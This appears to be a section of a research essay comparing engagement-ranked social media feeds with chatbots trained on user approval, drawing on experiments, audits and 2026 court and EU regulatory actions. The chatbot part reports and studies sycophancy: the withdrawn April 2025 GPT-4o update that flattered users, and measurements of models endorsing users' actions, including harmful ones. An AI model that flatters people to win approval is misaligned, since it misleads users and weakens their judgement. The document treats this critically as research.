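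The last is whether the unmeasured work competes with the measured work or benefits from it. Learning arithmetic probably helps with most later schooling, which would fit the findings of Mansfield and Slichter. Follow-up appointments at an eye hospital use the same doctors and hours as first appointments, so a target for one can easily leave less time for the other.

Researchers inferred these conditions from a few well-studied schemes whose results they already knew, and nobody has tested the conditions by using them to predict the results of new schemes. An institution unsure whether its scheme meets them can take a second measurement that its staff have no reason to influence. Chicago's supervised retest, the National Assessment and the records of all heart attack patients each revealed something the rewarded score had hidden.

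## Feeds ranked by engagement

A social media company learns within seconds whether someone has clicked on a post, while schools and hospitals may wait months for the results that governments reward. Most large platforms use clicks to decide what to show each person next. On Twitter, ranking by engagement selected political posts that were angrier than the ones users said they wanted. People whom researchers paid to leave Facebook or Instagram felt slightly better on average. Neither finding shows that ranking by engagement makes people's lives worse over months or years, and few researchers have tested that directly.

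### How software ranks a feed

The ranking software starts with a pool of posts it could show a user. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to take certain actions, such as liking or replying to it. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's software was predicting ten types of engagement in April 2023, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's software reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

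The weights can matter as much as the predictions. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a like counted for 0.5, a retweet for 1, a reply for 13.5 and a report to moderators for −369. Suppose the software is choosing between a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's insult about a political party. For the photo, it predicts a 12 per cent chance of a like, 1 per cent of a retweet and 1 per cent of a reply, which gives 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.135, or about 0.21. For the insult, the chances are 4, 2 and 5 per cent, which gives 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.675, or about 0.72.

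The software ranks the insult first, although the user is three times as likely to like the photo. If a reply had counted the same as a like, the photo would have ranked first, with a score of 0.075 to the insult's 0.065. The insult would also have ranked below the photo if the software had predicted a one-in-500 chance of a report, which would have cut the insult's score to about −0.02.

Companies also test whole ranking formulas by giving different versions to random groups of users and looking for the one that brings people back most often. The usual justification is that people's actions reveal their preferences, so a formula that gets more engagement must be giving them more of what they want.

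### Harm from a platform and harm from its ranking

Evidence that a platform makes people unhappy is not necessarily evidence against engagement ranking. Suppose a user's wellbeing would be 5 without the platform, 7 with a feed that shows the newest posts first, and 6 with a feed ranked by engagement. The platform with engagement ranking raises her wellbeing by 1 compared with not using it, but the ranking lowers her wellbeing by 1 compared with the newest-first feed. If the three figures were 5, 3 and 4, the platform would be harming her and the ranking would be reducing the harm.

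Paying people to quit a platform lets researchers compare life on it with life off it, which helps show whether the platform does net harm. To isolate the effect of the ranking, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change only which posts they see or in what order. This kind of experiment can show that users would be better off with a different ranking, even when the platform does them good overall.

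### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a company could make its users worse off by maximising engagement even if it cared only about pleasing them. They compare the company to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, though refilling it would probably have been kind if it had contained salad.

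In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one user, who looks at posts one at a time. Each post is worth v̄ on average to the reflective self, who could otherwise spend the time on something worth W. After each post, there is a probability q that the reflective self is still interested. Once that interest has gone, further posts are worth nothing to her and she would like to leave. But each post also has a probability p of gripping the impulsive self, who then moves on to the next one before the reflective self can intervene. The averages for a visit are:

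Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts she wanted to see, and the second covers those she saw only because she could not stop.

In this example, each post takes a minute, W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.8. The table shows what happens as the company chooses more gripping posts, first if their value stays at 2 and then if gripping posts are also better, with a value of 2 + 0.8p.

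| Chance that a post grips her (p) | Minutes per visit | Net value if posts are worth 2 | Net value if posts are worth 2 + 0.8p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 | 0 |

When posts are always worth 2, raising p from 0 to 0.8 lengthens her visits from 5 minutes to 9 and cuts their value to her from 5 to 1. At 0.9, a visit would last 14 minutes and leave her 4 points worse off, so she stops using the platform. The company sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero. When gripping posts are also better, increasing engagement benefits her at first but eventually harms her.

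The company cannot tell from visit lengths alone which situation it is in. If it improved its posts so that her interest lasted longer, with q at 0.9 and p at 0, her visits would last 10 minutes and be worth 10. With q at 0.8, p at about 0.83 and posts worth 2, her visits would also last 10 minutes but be worth nothing.

The model treats the reflective self's valuation as the correct one, which is inconsistent with some theories of wellbeing. It also assumes that the user knows roughly what a visit will be worth, so she stays away once visits would leave her worse off than doing something else. Maximising engagement can therefore take away everything she gains from the platform, but it cannot do her net harm unless she underestimates the platform's pull or has some other reason to stay.

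### How much use people would rather avoid

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones to find out how closely real users resemble the one in the model. Their paper, *Digital Addiction*, defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use it more than they would have chosen in advance. This definition is looser than a clinical diagnosis. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

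The researchers let a randomly chosen group of participants set daily limits on their own apps, which in most cases they could not override immediately. They were not paid to set limits, but 78 per cent set ones tight enough to restrict their use. The group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. People with no self-control problems would have little reason to restrict themselves.

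Separately, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

Because habits last, unwanted use today leads to more use later. Allcott and colleagues built this into an economic model and estimated that people would spend 48 fewer minutes a day on these apps, or 31 per cent less time, if they had no self-control problems. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to incentives. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people were using their phones more than usual.

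Participants who had no limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent. So the assumption that users can foresee what will happen may be roughly right, at least for time spent. The payments helped people concentrate and avoid distraction, but did not significantly change happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

The figure of 31 per cent does not measure what the platforms' algorithms do to people, although it is sometimes taken that way. It includes time spent in web browsers, which have no ranked feed, and someone might find it just as hard to put down a feed that showed the newest posts first.

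### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their score on an index of subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They knew less about the news afterwards, but their political views were less polarised.

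A much larger experiment took place before the 2020 presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to recruit 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone experienced deactivating an account. Participants reported before and after how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

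Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.041. On average, this is like 4 in 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. Across hundreds of trials, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness have an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook had about 22 per cent of the effect of a typical treatment, and leaving Instagram about 15 per cent.

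A small average effect can hide larger effects on some groups. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for other groups were less than half as large and could have been due to chance. For Facebook, people over 35 benefited more than younger users. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results need confirming. They found no significant difference between heavy and light users, which is surprising if time on the platform causes the harm.

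The results could understate or overstate the effect of social media as a whole. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of theirs on other apps. Many of those apps also have ranked feeds, so the experiment mostly compares one platform with its rivals. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited took part, and people who agree to give up Facebook for $25 a week may be those who get the least from it.

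Researchers in seven earlier experiments asked people to stay off social media for at least a week. Their estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations, with a weighted average of 0.11, but the largest came from a study of only 140 people. Allcott and colleagues also checked what they would have concluded without random assignment, by comparing heavier users with lighter ones or following the same people over time. These methods gave misleading answers, sometimes with the wrong sign, which is a reason for caution about the hundreds of studies that report only correlations.

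Leaving also has drawbacks. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow et al., 2024), a separate report on the same experiment, found that people who left Facebook knew less about general news, though they may also have believed less online misinformation. People who left either platform took less part in politics, mainly online. Someone who relies on Facebook for local news or to organise a campaign could be worse off without it even if the average user feels a little better.

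One study suggests that a platform can do harm without a ranked feed. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 to estimate that it lowered students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so engagement ranking cannot have caused the decline, though students comparing themselves with one another might have.

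### When nobody wants to leave alone

All of these experiments removed a few people from a platform while their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students, with real money at stake, to put a value on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If other students stayed, TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to leave and Instagram users wanted $47. But TikTok users would have paid $28, and Instagram users $10, for everyone, including themselves, to leave.

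By these figures, the average user is $87 worse off without TikTok when others are still on it than when everyone is off it. This gives people a reason to stay on a platform they wish did not exist, so they lose the protection in the two-selves model, where a user who gains nothing leaves. A company could keep raising engagement long after most of its users would prefer the platform to disappear.

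The valuations are hard to interpret as measures of wellbeing. Few students have experienced a campus without social media, so they were guessing what it would be like, and their guesses covered only four weeks. The results also provide no evidence about the effects of ranking, because a TikTok that showed the newest videos first could trap people in the same way if all their friends used it.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

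Milli and colleagues examined the ranking itself. In February 2023, for each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets in the user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet in random order. Because the newest tweets already reflected users' choices of whom to follow, the comparison shows what the ranking adds to those choices.

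| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness that readers felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
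| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers felt more of every emotion in the survey when tweets were ranked by engagement. The researchers had expected this ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed people return to a platform that puts them in a good mood. They also used GPT-4, a language model, to rate how angry and hostile the tweets were, and its ratings broadly matched the readers' ratings.

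For political tweets, the results resemble those of the two-selves model. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed, but users wanted the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed. Over all tweets, however, they slightly preferred the ranked feed.

Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, −1 if she did not and 0 if she was indifferent. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up a new feed, which contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed and made readers happier.

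A drawback of ranking by users' stated wishes is that people mostly wanted to see less from their political opponents. The new feed had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the other side as before. Like engagement, stated wishes are a proxy, and a feed that follows them closely may leave people less able to understand those they disagree with. In a further test, the researchers broke ties between tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, which greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. But they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions could get different results.

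The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It could also understate the effect of ranking, because if people write angrier tweets since anger gets engagement, the newest-first feed will also be angrier than it would otherwise be.

Another experiment helps explain why a company might keep such a formula. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements.

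### Changing only the feed

Longer experiments have found weaker effects on political attitudes than the audit might suggest. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed for three months around the 2020 election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil language on Facebook, but more material from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. The change had no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

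This is good evidence that a few months of engagement ranking does little to change an individual's politics. It is weaker evidence about a world without engagement ranking, because everyone else was still writing for ranked feeds. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) added that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the experiment may have contained less misinformation than usual.

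More recent experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find political effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Those who switched away from it did not move in the opposite direction, perhaps because they still followed accounts they had found through the ranking. If so, experiments that turn a ranking off, as Guess and colleagues' did, may miss changes that happened when people first encountered it.

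Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved posts that expressed hostility to opponents or contempt for democracy up or down the X feeds of 1,256 users over ten days during the 2024 campaign. This shifted users' feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment tested only one type of content that engagement ranking can promote, so it doesn't measure the effect of the ranking formula as a whole.

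| Study | Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues | Facebook or no Facebook for four weeks | The platform's effect on wellbeing |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 election | Facebook or Instagram against mostly other apps | The platform's effect on mood, relative to its rivals |
| Allcott and colleagues, screen time | Use with and without limits or payments | How much use people would rather avoid |
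| Bursztyn and colleagues | Leaving alone or leaving together | The platform's value to users, including the cost of missing out |
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked or newest-first tweets | The ranking's effect on content and immediate reactions |
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked or newest-first feeds for three months | The ranking's effect on use and political attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked or newest-first feeds for seven weeks | The ranking's effect on use and political attitudes |
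| Piccardi and colleagues | More or less hostile posts for ten days | The effect of one kind of content on feelings about opponents |

Studies that measure mood or wellbeing over several weeks compare people with and without access to a platform, while those that isolate ranking mostly measure political outcomes and immediate reactions. A year-long randomised test like the one suggested earlier for the language app would fill most of this gap, and the platforms could run it more easily than anyone else.

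### Verdicts and regulatory findings in 2026

Courts and regulators have begun to treat the design of these platforms as a source of harm. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for designing platforms that addict young users. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to the Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), she claimed that features including recommendation algorithms and autoplay had contributed to severe body dysmorphia, depression and suicidal thoughts. The jury awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70 per cent.

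Meta argued that teenagers' mental health is too complex to blame on a single app, and both Meta and Google said they would appeal. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that in June a judge refused to overturn the verdict.

Jurors saw evidence of what the company wanted in internal Meta documents about attracting and keeping children and teenagers. According to one, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps. But the verdict concerns one person's injuries and a combination of features, so it does not establish that she would have been healthier with the same apps and a different ranking formula, or that the typical user suffers harm. A New Mexico jury had found Meta liable a day earlier, but The News International's *‘Addictive by design’: Meta, YouTube found liable in historic verdict* describes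 that case as concerning minors' exposure to sexually explicit material and predators, a different complaint.

European regulators have come closer to challenging the ranking itself. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, so the European Commission can act without proving that a particular person was injured. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

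Nairametrics' *EU rules TikTok’s addictive design breaches law, risks 6% global turnover fine* (2026) reports that the Commission examined TikTok's internal risk assessments, company data and research on behavioural addiction. The Commission considered the app's one-hour daily limit for teenagers ineffective because they could easily dismiss the warning. That fits the experiment with phone limits, where people used their phones less when they could not immediately override a limit.

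A Commission spokesman also said that 7 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on TikTok, and that 13- to 18-year-olds used it more than any other platform after midnight, according to TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*. These figures are a reason to worry about sleep, but they don't show how much of this use the recommendations cause, or how long the same children would spend on a feed that worked differently.

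In July the Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, reports that Meta would have to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion. These features keep a session going whatever posts the ranking formula selects. In the two-selves model, they would do the most harm on a feed of gripping, low-value posts and little or none on a feed that people were glad to have read. Banning them could therefore help some users a great deal and only inconvenience others.

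Regulators have had trouble separating these elements partly because "addictive design" has no precise definition. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, argues that the term best describes a whole service, in which interface features, personal data and algorithms work together to maximise engagement. On that view, it would be artificial to blame the ranking alone. But regulators need evidence about each element to know whether changing the ranking's objective would be enough, or whether infinite scroll has to go as well.

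The action most directly aimed at ranking came in November 2026, when the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed, the app's main stream of recommended videos, because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). Researchers once similarly claimed that YouTube's recommendations led people step by step to political extremes, but later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. The claim may be more accurate for TikTok, whose feed depends much less on whom a user follows, but researchers need to test it in the same way.

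## Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a feed selects from posts people have already written, so a chatbot's developer can train it to produce whatever users approve of. In April 2025, OpenAI gave user approval a larger role in training ChatGPT, and the resulting version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within a week. Experiments have since found that a flattering chatbot makes people more certain they were right in a quarrel, and that a warmer one leaves them sadder when conversations end. Trials that followed people for several weeks found small or no effects on loneliness or wellbeing, but they did not compare a chatbot trained on approval with the same chatbot trained on something else.

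### From a rating to a reward

A chatbot's language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer gives it a prompt, scores the replies it writes and adjusts it so that high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, including whether a reply is correct, is safe and is liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

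Approval can take the form of a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a choice between two replies. People cannot rate every reply a model writes during training, so developers usually take the reward from a reward model.

Suppose the language learner leaves a family dinner early because she cannot follow the Spanish, and her husband's parents are hurt. She asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. A candid reply would suggest that she apologise, and a flattering one would say she did nothing wrong. Suppose also that the developer's main signal favours the candid reply, while users' ratings favour the flattering one.

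| Reply | Main signal | Users' rating | Total if the rating has no weight | Total if its weight is 0.2 | Total if its weight is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The chatbot gives the flattering reply once the rating carries more than a third of the total weight. If two engineers each proposed raising this weight by 0.2, either change would look safe when tested alone, but together they would make the chatbot flatter the user.

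The learner rates the reply a minute after reading it, so her rating stays the same whether her husband's parents later forgive her or stop inviting her to dinner. She can account only for the effects she foresees, and a reply that assures her she did nothing wrong gives her little reason to think about them. Because every user rates at this early point, collecting more ratings only gives a more precise estimate of how much people like a reply before they act on it.

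A developer could ask the user again six months later, but by then she might have had hundreds of conversations with the chatbot, and it would be hard to work out which reply had made a difference.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024. According to the company, the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or approved of them without good reason. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophantic models as "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators". In the same way, the wrong but authoritative answer about grammar came to dominate under heavy optimisation.

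The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The model's memory of a user also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that this happened in general.

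OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The update did well on the company's standard test questions, which cover areas such as maths, coding and general usefulness. A small number of users also tried it and seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how they used the product. But this trial was unlikely to reveal a problem, because it measured much the same approval that OpenAI had just added to the training.

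Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said it felt slightly off. But nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

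By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, the problem was clear from early use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI wrote in its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

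Of the chatbot evidence discussed here, this episode bears most directly on the training objective, but it was far from a controlled test. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Neither of its accounts reports the effect of removing only the thumbs data or measures how the flattery affected users.

The quick rollback is evidence against premise 4, that nothing corrects the course in time, at least for faults that people notice quickly. A user can recognise obvious flattery within a conversation or two. If an update made people slightly less likely to call their friends, two days of monitoring would not reveal it, and they might keep rating the chatbot highly.

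OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before releases and would block a release over it even if users reacted well. It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than it had seen a year earlier. Flattery matters more in those conversations than in a request for help with a spreadsheet.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from several companies. They used three sets of text:

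- 3,027 requests for personal advice;
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong;
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

They then measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

Their headline result, that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", almost certainly means a gap of 49 percentage points rather than a relative increase of 49 per cent. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39 per cent of the time when they took a clear side, so a relative increase of 49 per cent would put the models at about 58 per cent. The model-by-model figures in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title range from 77 to 94 per cent and average about 87, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate and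 more than double it. The published paper gives the gap on advice as 48 per cent, so it means percentage points there.

| Source of the reply | Endorsed the user when asked for advice | Endorsed a potentially harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39% | Not measured |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 29% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 80% | 25% |
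| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 22% |

These percentages leave out replies that took no explicit side, and most replies took none. GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user in 39 per cent of all its replies to requests for advice, compared with 12 per cent for people. When all replies are counted, two of the 11 models endorsed users no more often than people did, but most still did so much more often. The size of the gap therefore depends on whether one counts replies that offer suggestions without passing judgement.

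On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases where other users had not. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch because a park had no bins. A human reply pointed out that the park expected visitors to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The researchers selected posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer, so the human rate of endorsement is zero by design, and a model that disagreed with the forum for good reasons would still have looked sycophantic.

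GPT-5, the newest model in the study, endorsed people who asked for advice about as often as GPT-4o did. It explicitly endorsed harmful acts less often, in about 4 per cent of all its replies compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o. But it rarely objected to them either, since 92 per cent of its replies took no explicit side. The tests ended in August 2025, so they don't cover models released in 2026.

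This part of the research measured a model behaviour but did not examine its causes. The wide differences between models on harmful acts suggest that developers have some control over the behaviour, but they do not show how much of it comes from training on approval.

### Flattery and quarrels

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how flattery affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one, a man told his parents at a family Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife, who was in the same house, had miscarried. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all four disputes, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Each participant read a reply that either supported or criticised the writer.

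In the third, more realistic experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards, participants in all three experiments rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The table compares the ratings of those who received support with the ratings of those who received criticism.

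| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a friendly or neutral writing style | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

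Neither the style of the reply nor its label significantly affected these two outcomes. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support.

Participants also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the model again. This helps explain how training on approval could produce sycophancy without anyone intending it. A developer who used such ratings as a reward would be training the model to agree with people in disputes, even when those people had behaved badly.

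An important weakness of this comparison is that the critical chatbot was told to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so. Users also preferred the flattering chatbot to one that always found fault with them, and they might have liked a fair one just as much.

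It is also unclear whether the flattered people in the live chat were making a mistake. The researchers chose ambiguous conflicts in which either side might have been reasonable, and they heard only one side. Someone who had done nothing wrong might be better off not apologising. Participants had less at stake in the imagined disputes, but these are stronger evidence of distorted judgement because the forum's verdict offers at least a rough standard.

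All three experiments tested a model behaviour over a single session. They recorded what people said they would do, but did not check whether those people later apologised or whether their relationships suffered. A slightly greater reluctance to apologise could fade by the next morning, or it could do serious harm if it recurred in every argument for years.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran longer trials with 3,534 British adults. Participants talked to chatbots that ranged from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". The warm ones joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and expressed interest in the user.

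The researchers controlled this warmth with a steering vector. A language model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is a pattern of changes to those numbers. By training on examples, the researchers found a pattern that makes replies warmer. While the model was writing, they could add more or less of the pattern, or subtract it to make replies colder. If the model used only two numbers, (2, 5), and the pattern were (1, −1), adding half the pattern would give (2.5, 4.5) and subtracting half would give (1.5, 5.5). Unlike a written instruction to be friendly, this adjustment is easy to make in small steps and hard for a user to override.

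In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics. The table shows how much higher people in the main trial scored, on scales from 0 to 100, with a relationship-seeking chatbot than with a relationship-avoiding one.

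| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

In the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from the cold chatbots' rising ratings. A developer who relied on ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much warmth people wanted after a month.

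By contrast, separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with warmer chatbots. The researchers measured it by asking how sad people felt when conversations ended. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this decline was steeper with warmer chatbots.

At the end, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had only one conversation. Overall, whether the chatbot was warm or cold made no significant difference. Four weeks with a warm chatbot also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect on this a month later.

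Kirk and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that wanting can continue after liking fades, a separation that other researchers have demonstrated in rats. They found that 23 per cent of participants grew more distressed at parting from the chatbot while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

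Sadness at parting is a loose measure of wanting, though. People can be sad when a holiday ends without wanting to book another. The trial also fixed how often participants talked to the chatbot, so it could not test whether attachment made them use it more. The results depend largely on participants' reports of their own feelings, but some of the best evidence for wanting without liking comes from people who misjudge what they want.

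The effects on wellbeing were much smaller. Before and after the four weeks, participants completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection, which the researchers combined into scores for emotional and social health. Emotional health was almost identical with warm and cold chatbots, differing by 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health differed by 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). Warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

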